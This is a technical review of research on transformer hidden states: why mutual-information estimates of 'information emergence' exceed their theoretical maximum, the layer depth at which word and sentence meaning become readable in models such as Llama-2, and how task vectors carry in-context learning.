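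Comparing lists of countries with lists of colours provides another check. When the researchers cut the countries from 25 to 15, GPT-2 XL's value at the fourth item fell from 28.4 to 17.2, which they attribute to less diverse demonstrations. Fifteen colours allow exactly as many lists as fifteen countries, so the calculated entropies for one to four items are the same, at 3.9, 7.7, 11.4 and 15.0. The estimates were 3.6, 7.4, 11.2 and 15.9 for colours, and 3.3, 7.2, 11.4 and 17.2 for countries. They depend mostly on the number of options and little on what the words refer to.

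### Why the layers pass everything on

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely lead to different last-token states in a decoder-only transformer. The exact mutual information therefore almost always equals its maximum, which is set by the entropy.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are smooth enough, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has no volume, so it's enough to find one choice of weights for which the two states differ. If the prompts differ at an early token, for example, an attention head can be set to attend almost entirely to that token. Random initial weights then give different states with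 probability one. Training preserves this because, except on a set of weights with no volume, a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of weight space but can't flatten it.

A transformer cut off after an intermediate layer is still a transformer, so the proof also applies to intermediate layers. One can construct exceptions by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. Rounding the weights to a few bits also breaks the proof's assumptions, but the researchers found no identical states in the models they rounded to four bits. In a more demanding test on GPT-2 Small and a small Gemma 3 model, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, added each token in the vocabulary to each prompt in turn, and found no identical states among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

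If each state identifies the text so far, then knowing M(l) is enough to work out the text and therefore M(l+1). The mutual information between them is the entropy of the text, and the formula for IE becomes

exact IE = H(whole sequence) − average H(single token)

Neither term depends on the layer or the model. Four countries give 18.2 − 4.6 = 13.6 bits, taking the first country as the baseline, as Chen and colleagues do for lists. Since the theorem holds before training as well, a transformer with random weights would have the same exact IE as a trained one. (The embeddings that enter the first layer are an exception, because a comma's embedding contains nothing about earlier words.)

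The measured values are almost flat across layers. For the second animal in a list, GPT-2 XL's estimates lie between 6.88 and 6.90 at all 11 layers in the paper's table. For the first token in OpenOrca, they lie between 8.34 and 8.44. Estimates for later tokens vary more, but without a clear trend. Because the layers behave alike, the researchers report averages over them. A measure that changes so little with depth can't show at which layer meaning appears.

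It is also unclear which layers the 11 rows represent. The paper lists GPT-2 XL as having 12 layers, but it has 48, and the smallest GPT-2 has 12. Twelve states would give 11 adjacent pairs. The researchers may have measured only part of GPT-2 XL, or a different model. The comparison with entropy should come out the same either way.

This problem arose earlier in research on how networks change during training. Several researchers had reported that the mutual information between a network's input and its hidden layers falls late in training, as if the network were compressing the input. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed that the exact value can't change in the networks studied, because their weights and activation functions add no randomness. In one experiment with 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is ln 4,096, or 8.3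 nats, throughout. The earlier researchers saw a fall because they sorted each neuron's output into bins before calculating. Their estimates measured clustering, since more inputs landed in the same bins as training brought inputs of the same class closer together. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that estimating mutual information to study training is unwarranted in deterministic networks like these.

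Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every hidden neuron, which gave them a quantity that does change. States that lie closer together than the noise become impossible to tell apart, and the mutual information becomes roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinct. The network made about 50 errors on a validation set of handwritten digits with or without a small amount of noise. IE includes no such noise, so in principle even a tiny difference between two states counts in full.

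Strangely, the exact formula also gives random strings a higher IE than real sentences when their tokens are equally common, because rules that connect words reduce the number of possible sequences. If the countries had to appear in alphabetical order, there would be only 12,650 lists of four, and their entropy would fall from 18.2 to 13.6 bits. If the first country determined the other three, IE would be zero. Grammar and topic create many such connections between the words of a real sentence, but not between words drawn at random.

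### Why the estimates exceed the maximum

Hidden states have too many dimensions for anyone to calculate their mutual information directly from samples. Chen and colleagues use a method called MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimator), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains a second network, f, to give high scores to matched pairs of states and low scores to mismatched pairs. In a matched pair, both states come from the same sequence at adjacent layers. In a mismatched pair, they come from different sequences. The estimate, in nats, is

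average of f over matched pairs − ln(average of e^f over mismatched pairs)

and training pushes it as high as possible.

This works well as long as some mismatched pairs look like matched ones. Two different lists can both begin with "France, Mexico,", in which case their states at "Mexico" are identical. Let q be the share of mismatched pairs that agree by accident in this way, and suppose f gives a score of F to every pair that agrees and 0 to the rest. The estimate is then

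F − ln(1 − q + q e^F)

As F grows, the estimate levels off at ln(1/q). Pairing each of the 303,600 lists with another at random gives about 505 pairs with the same first two countries, which sets the limit at 9.2 bits, the correct value. Only about 21 pairs have the same first three. A large network could learn so few as exceptions, which may be why the estimates begin to drift there. No two lists match in all four countries, so q is zero at the fourth. The estimate then equals F, which the network can keep raising for as long as training continues.

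McAllester and Stratos (2018) explain in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that the average of e^f can depend mostly on pairs so rare that the sample contains none. A lower bound that holds with high confidence must allow for such pairs, so the formula can't guarantee more than ln N from N samples. For 300,000 samples this is 12.6 nats, or 18.2 bits. They also prove a looser limit that applies to every possible method. If a lower bound is valid for all distributions with 99 percent confidence, then in at least 96 percent of samples it will be no higher than 2 ln N + 5. Here that is 30.2 nats, or 43.6 bits, which is still below OpenLlama's 52.3.

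The same paper identifies an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. It recommends estimating mutual information as the difference between two estimated entropies. The result is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound, but this method handled large values of mutual information better in the paper's experiments.

Chen and colleagues evaluate f on the sequences they trained it on, and their algorithm keeps the highest value from 10,000 rounds of training. Both choices push the IE estimates up further. The estimates can also be too low. When the researchers put a space before the fourth country, which changes its token but not the number of possible lists, the estimate for GPT-2 XL at the final comma fell from 29.5 to 5.2. The exact value is 18.2 in both cases.

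This instability is a known weakness of the method. Song and Ermon's *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) proved that under some conditions MINE's variance can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. It also found that existing estimators violated basic rules, including the data processing inequality and the rule that information from independent sources adds up. *MIST* (2025), a newer estimator that learns from examples how to estimate mutual information, still fails tests of both rules.

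The units are uncertain too. The paper's formula converts nats to bits, and the value for one country (4.7) fits log₂ 25 = 4.6 bits. But the value for one animal (2.8) fits ln 16 = 2.8 nats, not log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Later animals fit neither unit well. The value for the fourth is about 16.9, while the expected value is 15.4 bits or 10.7 nats. Two of the tables presented as IE seem to show mutual information before the subtraction. Their values for the first token are between 2.8 and 12.6, but IE must be zero there because a sequence of one token is the same as the token alone.

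### Larger models, repetition and machine-written text

Chen and colleagues also report that IE rises with model size. In the table above, that rise comes from the estimates for four countries, all of which are impossible. For up to three countries, where the estimates are at least roughly right, the four models are within 0.3 of one another. One reason for the rise may be that larger models have wider hidden states. The estimator's layers start at the width of its input and halve each time, so a wider model also gets a larger estimator.

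In a second comparison, eight models of 100 million to 20 billion parameters were given two solved arithmetic problems and a third to solve. IE rose steeply between 1 and 10 billion parameters, and accuracy improved at around 10 billion. But the scale of the IE plot runs to 250, while three one-digit problems allow at most a million different prompts, which can carry at most 19.9 bits of information. These values are therefore poor evidence that larger models extract more meaning.

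The claimed link between IE and hallucination comes from longer lists. GPT-2 XL named a new country 88 percent of the time when the prompt contained four countries, but only 22 percent of the time when it contained six, and it often kept repeating "United States of America". The standard deviation of IE grew from 2.6 to 7.2 as the lists lengthened from four countries to six, and the researchers suggest that an unstable IE could help to detect such errors. A simpler explanation is that the errors and the instability both depend on the length of the list. A longer list leaves fewer countries to name and more to repeat, and it also takes the estimator further beyond its range. The reported value for six items is 82.5, while lists of six countries have an entropy of 26.9 bits.

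Other results in the paper don't fit these figures. One table shows GPT-2 XL's value rising by 34.8 at the fifth item, but a table that separates the categories shows rises of 3.6, 8.2 and 7.1 there. Errors also don't always increase with list length. When all the countries in the list were Asian and the model had to continue the pattern, accuracy rose from 15 percent with four items to 85 percent with six.

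For machine-written text, the researchers collected answers to OpenHermes questions from GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and Llama 3. They couldn't see the closed models' hidden states, so they ran the answers through GPT-2 XL and Gemma. By the eighth token, GPT-2 XL's estimate was 19.5 for human answers, 39.5 for GPT-4's and 45.2 for Claude 3 Opus's. The researchers attribute the higher estimates to language models choosing probable words, which reduces entropy more.

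The exact quantity should move the other way, however, because more predictable text has lower entropy and gives the layers less information to pass on. Unlike the lists, these answers come from a population large enough that it could in principle hold 40 bits or more, but 300,000 samples can't establish that it does. The estimator may still respond differently to the two kinds of text. That difference would apply only to large collections, since no single answer has an IE value, and it would reflect how GPT-2 XL represents the answers rather than how well GPT-4 understands anything.

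### Scrambled sentences

A shuffling experiment in the paper's last appendix best supports the original interpretation. Chen and colleagues shuffled the words of the OpenOrca sequences, turning text like "Today I went to the store with Mary." into "with . went store Mary the I to Today". At the seventh token, in one layer of GPT-2 XL, the estimate for the sequence was 17.3 for the original text and 11.6 for the shuffled text. The average for single tokens was 10.0 in both, so IE was about 7.2 before shuffling and 1.5 after.

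Entropy can't explain this. Shuffling 300,000 different sentences produces nearly 300,000 different strings, so the exact mutual information should hardly change. For the first few tokens it should even rise, because sentences often start with the same words and shuffling removes that pattern. Some other property of the states must be affecting the estimate.

The states of ordinary sentences may be easier to match from layer to layer. MINE's network has limited capacity and is trained for a limited time, so its output may behave more like the usable information described in the previous section than like mutual information. If so, a high value for ordinary text would show that word order affects how accessible the information is. This is the part of the authors' claim most worth following up.

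But it would not yet show that the states contain meaning. GPT-2 XL learned from ordinary text, so grammar, common phrases and familiar word pairs could all make its states more regular. The test also covers only one model and one layer. Oddly, the first token has nearly the same value in both versions (8.3). After a random shuffle, it should usually be one of the sentence's other words, which have values of about 10.3 on their own, so its value should be closer to 10. A convincing test would use several layers, evaluate f on new sequences, and compare nonsense with sentences that have the same number of different beginnings.

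### Information about a named target

Results are easier to interpret when they measure the information that states hold about a specific target. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) chose two targets, the input token at a position and the token that the network has to predict there. They trained transformers with the same architecture on the same text for three tasks. One model predicted the next word, like GPT. Another was a masked language model, which predicts hidden or replaced words from the words on both sides. The third translated English sentences, and they examined the part of it that reads the English.

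To avoid estimating mutual information between long vectors, they took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and grouped similar states at each layer into 10,000 clusters. They could then compute the mutual information between a token and its cluster label just by counting.

In the next-word model, information about the input token fell from layer to layer, while information about the next token rose. The translation model lost much less information about its input, which makes sense because translating a word depends on which word it is. In the masked model, information about the input token fell at first, as the state took in the surrounding context, then recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to predict the token. The researchers also separated input from output in this model by examining only the positions where a random word had replaced the original.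 At those positions, information about the replacement fell with depth and information about the original rose.

The fall in mutual information in the next-word model comes from the clustering. The exact value would not fall, because each state identifies the text so far. Each cluster contains 500 states on average, so a difference between two tokens counts only if it is large enough to put their states in different clusters. As with the bins that Goldfeld and colleagues examined, the curves show how the states are arranged, and different clusters could give different curves.

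Voita and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is hard to estimate, and they also checked their account with canonical correlation analysis, which measures how closely linear combinations of one layer's numbers match those of another. The change from one layer to the next shrank steadily with depth in the translation model but not in the two language models, which fits the idea that language models first collect context and then turn to prediction. Changing the training objective also affected the states much more than changing the random initial weights, and the findings held across datasets of different sizes.

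Each of these curves measures information about something specific, so it can be compared with what the model has to do. But the curves still measure information about tokens, and a measure of token identity would treat Georgia the country and Georgia the US state as the same. Finding the layer where the two separate requires a target that differs between them, such as the sense of the word.

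## At which depth does the meaning of ordinary text appear?

The depth at which meaning appears depends on the kind of meaning. For example, a model's states might represent "Georgia" as the country several layers before they reflect the meaning of the whole sentence. In two versions of Llama-2, the sense of a word is easiest to read about a fifth to a third of the way through the layers. Sentence meaning becomes readable at a similar depth or somewhat later, but researchers disagree about whether it is clearest in the middle layers or near the end. These results all come from ordinary text without demonstrations.

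### The pipeline in BERT

The first well-known answer came from research on BERT, a masked language model from Google. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) found that BERT's layers follow the same order as older language software, which labelled parts of speech, then analysed grammar, then dealt with meaning. Jawahar and colleagues reported a similar order in the same year. *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2024) summarises these findings as surface features (such as sentence length or the presence of a particular word) in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top.

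Decoder-only models differ from BERT in two ways that could change this order. First, in "the bank of the river", BERT's state at "bank" can draw on "river", but a decoder's can't because that word comes later. Second, BERT is trained to recover the word at a given position, so that word's meaning stays relevant up to the last layer, whereas a decoder is trained to predict the next word.

### Word meaning in context

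Liu and colleagues tested Llama-2 on Word-in-Context, a benchmark in which the task is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. At each layer, they compared the word's states in the two sentences by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They counted a similarity above a threshold as "same sense". They trained no classifier, but chose the threshold for each layer on 638 pairs and measured accuracy on another 1,400. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, and people reach 80 percent.

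Hidden states tend to cluster in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated words can have a high cosine similarity. The researchers standardised the states across samples to counter this. The table gives the best layer and its accuracy with and without standardisation.

| Input, and position of the state | Standardised | Not standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, sentence once, at the word | layer 11: 63.6% | layer 6: 60.9% |
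| Llama-2, sentence twice, at the word's second occurrence | layer 8: 68.1% | layer 9: 64.5% |
| Llama-2, question about the word, at the final colon | layer 21: 72.7% | layer 28: 71.1% |
| BERT-large, at the word | layer 22: 71.0% | layer 23: 67.8% |

This Llama-2 model has 32 layers and BERT-large has 24. In BERT, accuracy was highest near the top, as the pipeline picture predicts. In Llama-2, accuracy at the word rose through the lower layers and then fell, but it was still above chance at the last layer.

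Repeating the sentence helped because the second "bank" comes after the first "river". Verbs gained slightly more than nouns (6.9 points versus 5.9). Verbs often need context that comes later, and 19.2 percent of the target verbs were the first word of their sentence, where there is no earlier context.

The benchmark can't identify a single best layer. With 1,400 pairs, an accuracy near 65 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and standardising moved the best layer from 6 to 11 when the sentence appeared once. The position at which the state is read matters even more. For the third row, the researchers used prompts of the form `In this sentence "the bank of the river", "bank" means in one word:` and read the state at the final colon, where the model has to predict a word for the sense. Accuracy there was highest at layer 21, long after the layers where the sense could be read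 at the word itself.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports a different score, also based on cosine similarity, which falls as the senses of a word separate. In the 40-layer Llama-2 13B, the lowest of the five values listed was 0.262 at layer 10, and by layer 15 the score had risen to 0.456. This low point, a quarter of the way through the model, is close to what Liu and colleagues found in the smaller Llama-2. The list stops at layer 20, so the score could fall again in later layers. In the 12-layer BERT, the score was lowest at the last layer, but in ELECTRA, another bidirectional model, it was lowest at layer 6 and more than doubled by the last layer. Reading in both directions is therefore not enough to keep the senses apart in the top layers.

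Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between representations of the same word used in two senses, such as "bear" in "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". In Qwen2.5-32B, the median distance was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle layers and 0.42 in the late layers. GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-3B showed the same rise and partial fall. However, the next-token predictions read from intermediate layers by early exit grew further apart with depth.

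The two sentences in a pair differ in most of their other words as well as in the sense of the ambiguous one, so the distance between them may not come from the sense alone. A control with reordered sentences ("The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat") gave much smaller distances at every layer, with a median of 0.22 in Llama's middle layers compared with 0.55 for the ambiguous words. This rules out position as the explanation, but not the different context words. A better control would use "bear" to mean the animal in two otherwise unrelated sentences. Word-in-Context includes pairs with the same sense, so it is the stronger test of which layers separate senses.

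Scott and colleagues also patched the state at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other. In the late layers, about 95 percent of the ten most likely next tokens then matched those predicted for the source sentence. This is causal evidence, but a high figure is almost inevitable so close to the output. One of their example pairs, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", can't test anything at "bank" because the sentences are identical through that word, so the states there are identical too.

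A smaller piece of evidence suggests that the meanings of single words appear in earlier layers than relations between them. The forum post *I have been poking around with LLMs* trained classifiers on the states of Llama-3.2-3B for short texts such as "An apple", to predict properties such as whether the object is edible. These classifiers were most accurate at layers 2 to 7 of 28, while classifiers for relations between two items were most accurate at layers 8 to 12. "An apple" is unambiguous, so the early layers may only have to make stored facts about the word easier to read.

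### Syntax and sentence meaning

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences that share grammar and about 2,000 that share meaning. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" has the same sequence of parts of speech as "A clever fox hid behind a bush" but an unrelated meaning. "We must carefully observe the rules" means roughly the same as "The rules must be followed with care" but has a different structure. Their main model was DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and is far larger than the other models in this section. They repeated the tests on Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B.

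Their measure asks whether neighbours stay neighbours. For each original sentence, it finds the nearest other original. It then takes the partners of those two sentences and ranks how close they are, with 1 meaning nearest. The researchers do the same in the other direction and compute

similarity = 1 − (average rank among partners + average rank among originals) / N

where N is the number of pairs. If the neighbours always match, the result is close to 1. If the two sets are unrelated, each average rank is about N/2 and the result is 0.

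For pairs with the same grammar, similarity was above 0.7 at every layer. With 2,098 pairs, a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of about 315, so it is less impressive than it sounds. For paraphrases, similarity was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and fell clearly only at the last layer. So syntax appears before meaning, as in BERT, but it remains after meaning appears.

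The early score for syntax may come largely from the words themselves. "The" and "A" are both articles, and "at" and "behind" are both prepositions. Such words probably have similar embeddings before any layer has processed them, so a high score in the first layers is weak evidence that the model has analysed the grammar.

The researchers then tried to remove each kind of information. They averaged the states of many sentences with the same parts of speech, so that the differences in meaning largely cancelled out and left a vector for the syntax. For meaning, they averaged the states of a sentence's translations into six languages. To remove such a vector c from a sentence's state x, they subtracted the part of x that points along c:

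x − (x·c / |c|²) c

The table shows the effect on two tests in DeepSeek-V3, each at its best layer. In the first, a linear classifier had to identify which of 96 part-of-speech patterns a sentence followed. The second measured how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three most similar candidates.

| Removed from the state | Pattern identified | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
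| The sentence's meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Another sentence's meaning | 85% | 83% |
| The sentence's syntax | 10% | 90% |
| Another pattern's syntax | 81% | 85% |

On these tests, the two kinds of information separate well, and removing syntax even makes paraphrases easier to find. On the neighbour measure, however, removing syntax made paraphrases noticeably less similar, especially in the central layers, while removing meaning hardly affected the similarity of sentences with the same grammar. The researchers conclude that syntax is the more independent of the two. The gain from 85 to 90 percent doesn't fit that conclusion easily, so it's safer to say only that the two are partly separable.

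The vectors for syntax and meaning together accounted for at most about 40 percent of the squared length of the states in the central layers. Something else makes up the rest, or the averages capture only part of the syntax and meaning. The original sentences were also short, at six to ten words each.

During the training of Pythia-6.9B, the share of squared length for syntax peaked early, at up to about half, while the share for meaning built up later. This order resembles the order across layers.

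### The high-dimensional phase

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) first looked for a change in the shape of the states, then examined what the states contain. They used five 32-layer models (OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B) and 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three collections: novels, Wikipedia articles and a broad mixture of web text, books and code. They represented each sequence by the state at its last token.

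A state in these models has 4,096 numbers, but the states of real texts vary in fewer independent ways. Their intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent features needed to describe how they vary locally. For example, a crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, although locating a point on it in a room takes three coordinates.

The researchers estimated the dimension from distances between neighbouring points. If points fill d dimensions evenly, the number within a distance r grows in proportion to r^d, so doubling the number of neighbours multiplies the distance by about 2^(1/d). In 2 dimensions, a point's 64th-nearest neighbour is about 1.41 times as far away as its 32nd, but in 20 dimensions it is only about 1.035 times as far. They found the d that best fits these ratios over all the points.

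The intrinsic dimension was in the tens at every layer and had a clear peak. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23.

Two controls link the peak to language. When the researchers shuffled the tokens, which keeps their frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, the dimension stayed low across all layers. Untrained models had no peak, and in saved copies of Pythia the peak grew over the course of training.

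To find out what changes at the peak, the researchers trained small nonlinear probes. Accuracy at predicting sentence length dropped sharply around the start of the phase. Accuracy rose on three tests of detecting whether a sentence had two adjacent words swapped, two clauses in the wrong order, or a word replaced at random ("The people needed a sense of chalk"), then generally levelled off within the phase and stayed level. Both the peak and the changes in probe accuracy came later in OPT, which suggests that the match between them is not a coincidence of depth.

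However, damaged sentences are also improbable, so a probe could detect them from signs of low probability in the states, even if the states don't represent what the sentences mean. The tests of transfer to other tasks don't have this weakness. Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also reached their highest accuracy within the phase and kept it in later layers, though they could achieve some of that accuracy on both tasks by detecting a few emotive words.

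The phase also started earlier in models that predicted text better. Across the 15 combinations of model and collection, the rank correlation between the starting layer and the average prediction error was 0.65. Cheng and colleagues suggest that starting the analysis early leaves more layers for refining the prediction. But the 15 points come from only five models, and the researchers didn't test whether suppressing the peak would make predictions worse.

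### Usefulness for other tasks

Many applications, such as searching documents or sorting them by topic, need one vector for a whole text and commonly take it from the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, covering classification, clustering and reranking (putting candidate texts in order of relevance). The models included Pythia-410M, BERT-base and Mamba-370M, which isn't a transformer. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer outperformed the last one, by 2 to 16 percent on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. In a conference talk on the work, Skean (2025) advised testing the layers from 20 to 70 percent of the depth.

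*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark with newer models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce embeddings. It also found that the last layer was not always the best, but its results for the middle layers differed from the earlier results. On classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, scores rose at first, dipped at 40 to 60 percent of the depth and then recovered. The best layers were usually among the last few. Reranking scores barely changed with depth, and clustering scores generally improved.

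Both results fit a broader finding of *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, that task-relevant information neither rises nor falls steadily with depth. Depth alone therefore doesn't show whether a layer is good, and in both cases the practical advice is to test several layers on the task.

Where a model's states change seems to depend more on its architecture than on whether it was trained to produce embeddings. Jiang and colleagues traced the main directions of variation from layer to layer and found where that path bends most sharply. The average relative depth of this bend was 0.56 in 13 encoder-based embedding models, 0.89 in 12 decoder-based ones and 0.78 in six base models. The texts' neighbourhoods also stabilised towards the final layers in the decoder-based embedding models, slightly more than in the base models. The decoder-based embedding models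 therefore resemble the base models more than they resemble the encoder-based ones.

### Token identity in later layers

Rizwan and colleagues used a linear probe at every layer to identify the token at a position from its state. Accuracy was high in the first layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before falling again near the end. If meaning simply replaced wording, we would expect accuracy to fall steadily across the layers.

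Cheng and colleagues saw something similar at a different position. Their probes used only the last token's state to predict which of 1,000 words occurred in the sentence. Accuracy fell sharply after the first few layers and tended to rise again after the high-dimensional phase. They suggest that concrete words become relevant again as the model prepares its output. This guess doesn't fully explain why words from the input should return, since the output is usually a different word.

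Given the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, these curves show how easily the token can be read, not whether the information is present. Still, the partial recovery differs from the steady decline that Voita and colleagues found in their next-word model.

Wording also still affects which texts look similar. In another experiment, Rizwan and colleagues compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that uses almost the same words. For "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes", the paraphrase begins "Individuals are positioned close to a table" and the distractor replaces "open" with "closed". The model succeeds if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. With random distances, it would succeed a third of the time.

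Success rates improved in the later layers, but failures on descriptions like this one remained common even there. Embedding models were nearly perfect on simpler items, where the distractor named a different person or place. They did much worse when only an attribute changed, such as from "open" to "closed", or a relation, such as from "inside" to "outside". This weakness also affects BERTScore, a popular measure of summary quality that compares hidden states. It rated a misleading text with overlapping words at least as high as the reference summary in 64 percent of cases.

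### Why the last layers often score worse

A state from the last layer only helps predict one token, while a state from a middle layer can also help predict words much later in the text, because later positions can attend to it.

After both "She sat on the river bank" and "She works at the savings bank", the next token is likely to be a full stop or a comma, so the final states at "bank" can be similar even though the senses differ. Training doesn't reward the model for keeping the sense prominent there, though it doesn't require the model to erase it either.

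The experiments mostly agree with this explanation. When Liu and colleagues repeated a sentence, they also read the state just before the word's second occurrence, where the model has to predict that word. Accuracy there rose with depth, while accuracy at the word itself rose and then fell. Copying could account for some of the rise, because the text repeats. BERT, which has to restore the word at the word's own position, did best near the top layer. The embedding models that Rizwan and colleagues tested are trained directly to produce useful final vectors, and their scores on semantic tasks rose sharply in the later layers.

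Next-token prediction can't be the only reason intermediate layers beat the last one, because Skean and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT-base, which is trained to restore hidden words. A last layer specialised for that task may still represent a whole text poorly.

### Where the studies disagree

| Study | What the states had to show | State used | Clearest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sense of a word | The word | 0.19–0.34 of depth |
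| Liu and colleagues | Sense of a word | Colon after a question | 0.66–0.88 |
| Acevedo and colleagues | Paraphrase | Last three tokens | Central layers |
| Cheng and colleagues | Damage, sentiment, toxicity | Last token | Level from about 0.2–0.6 onwards (later in OPT) |
| Skean and colleagues | Various tasks | Whole text | Often near 0.5 |
| Rizwan and colleagues | Various tasks | Whole text | Usually the last few layers |

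Some of these results are compatible because they concern different properties. For example, a word's sense can be clear a quarter of the way through the layers, and a sentence's meaning halfway through. The last two rows are harder to reconcile because both teams used tasks from the same benchmark.

The choice of model probably explains part of that conflict. Acevedo and colleagues found that paraphrase similarity in Gemma 3 12B peaked much earlier than in DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen2-7B and then fell to its lowest point, a minimum that the other two models lack. Rizwan and colleagues also found the mid-depth dip in Gemma 3, so two methods point to a weak region in the same model family. But Gemma can't be the whole explanation, because Rizwan and colleagues saw the dip in Llama 3.2 as well.

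Pooling also has a large effect. Averaging the tokens raised the similarity of paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3 and lowered the similarity of sentences with the same grammar, because averaging discards word order, which matters more for grammar than for meaning. In the distractor experiment, the dip appeared mainly in averaged states, while last-token states tended to stay level or improve slowly over the same layers. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Llama-based models, where probes on summed states separated classes of drugs almost perfectly, while probes on single tokens did much worse.

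The choice of measure can reverse the result, even for the same model. In GPT-2 Small, Scott and colleagues found the largest distances between ambiguous words in the middle layers, but *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* reported the best separation at the last layer, using a different score. Raw distance counts every difference between two states, including those unrelated to the word's sense. Trained classifiers can ignore irrelevant directions, which may be why Cheng and colleagues found that classifier accuracy stays level in late layers, where cosine similarity gets worse at separating senses.

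The same middle layer can also be both "compressed" and "high-dimensional", because the two descriptions come from different measurements. Skean and colleagues found compression by measuring how evenly the tokens of a single prompt spread over different directions. Cheng and colleagues found high dimension by comparing the last tokens of thousands of different texts. A few very large values can dominate the states within one prompt while the last tokens still vary from text to text in many independent ways.

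## At which depth does a language model work out a task from examples?

To continue "France, Paris; Japan, Tokyo; Egypt," correctly, a model has to bring information about the task to the final position, where it predicts the answer. Researchers can copy that information into a prompt that has no examples. This usually works best when they take it from, or insert it into, a layer between a third and a half of the way through the model. Experiments that read other positions or use other prompts give depths from a tenth to more than three quarters of the way through.

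### Moving a task into another prompt

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, 2023) asked whether a model condenses its demonstrations into one vector and applies that vector to the query. Their prompts look like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which the model should complete with "Yellow". They couldn't tell from an ordinary run, because the state at the last arrow can draw on both the query and the demonstrations at every layer.

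They therefore split the run in two. They replaced the query with a dummy, "Plum", ran the model, and saved the last arrow's state after some layer L. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone, replaced the arrow's state after layer L with the saved one, and ran the remaining layers. The saved state, called a task vector, contains nothing about corn, and the new prompt contains no demonstrations. If the model still answers "Yellow", the vector must have supplied the task.

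They tested 18 tasks with one-token answers, including letter puzzles, translation, grammar and facts, on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the best L for each model, the patched runs kept about 80 to 90 percent of the models' accuracy with demonstrations. With neither demonstrations nor a patch, accuracy was only 10 to 20 percent. On naming capitals, LLaMA 13B scored 17 percent with the query alone, 84 percent with the task vector and 86 percent with demonstrations. The patch worked poorly on some tasks, though. On English-to-Spanish translation, Pythia 2.8B scored 10, 26 and 76 percent in the same three conditions.

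Accuracy peaked at an intermediate L. Before the peak, the arrow has not yet collected enough information from the demonstrations. After it, few layers remain to read the query and find the answer, and the saved state increasingly points to the answer for the dummy query. The late fall therefore doesn't show that the task has disappeared from the state. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if it brings accuracy close to that of the full prompt and above that of the bare query, so a late layer can fail this test even if a probe could still read the task there.

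Oddly, the peak came at a similar layer number in models of different depths. The three LLaMA models have 32, 40 and 60 layers. If layer 14 were best in all three, its relative depth would be 0.44 in the smallest and 0.23 in the largest, so "the middle" would describe the largest poorly.

In another test, the demonstrations stayed in the prompt but showed a different task from the one the vector encoded. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector encoded "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time. When the demonstrations showed the next letter and the vector encoded uppercase, it produced the uppercase letter 77 percent of the time. Later layers could still attend to the demonstrations, so this is good evidence that those layers rely mainly on the vector.

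Early exit gave less consistent results. In LLaMA 13B, the capitals vector's top ten tokens included "capital" and "cities", but in Pythia 12B the top tokens were mostly single letters and common words. The Pythia vector still raised accuracy on capitals from 19 to 58 percent, so a state can contain usable task information that early exit doesn't reveal.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) published a related method in the same month, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They first averaged the last-token states of many prompts for one task. Adding the average for antonyms at layer 12 of GPT-J, which has 28 layers, made the model produce antonyms 24.3 percent of the time without examples in the prompt. A hidden state contains much more than the task, so they looked for the attention heads that carry the task to the last token.

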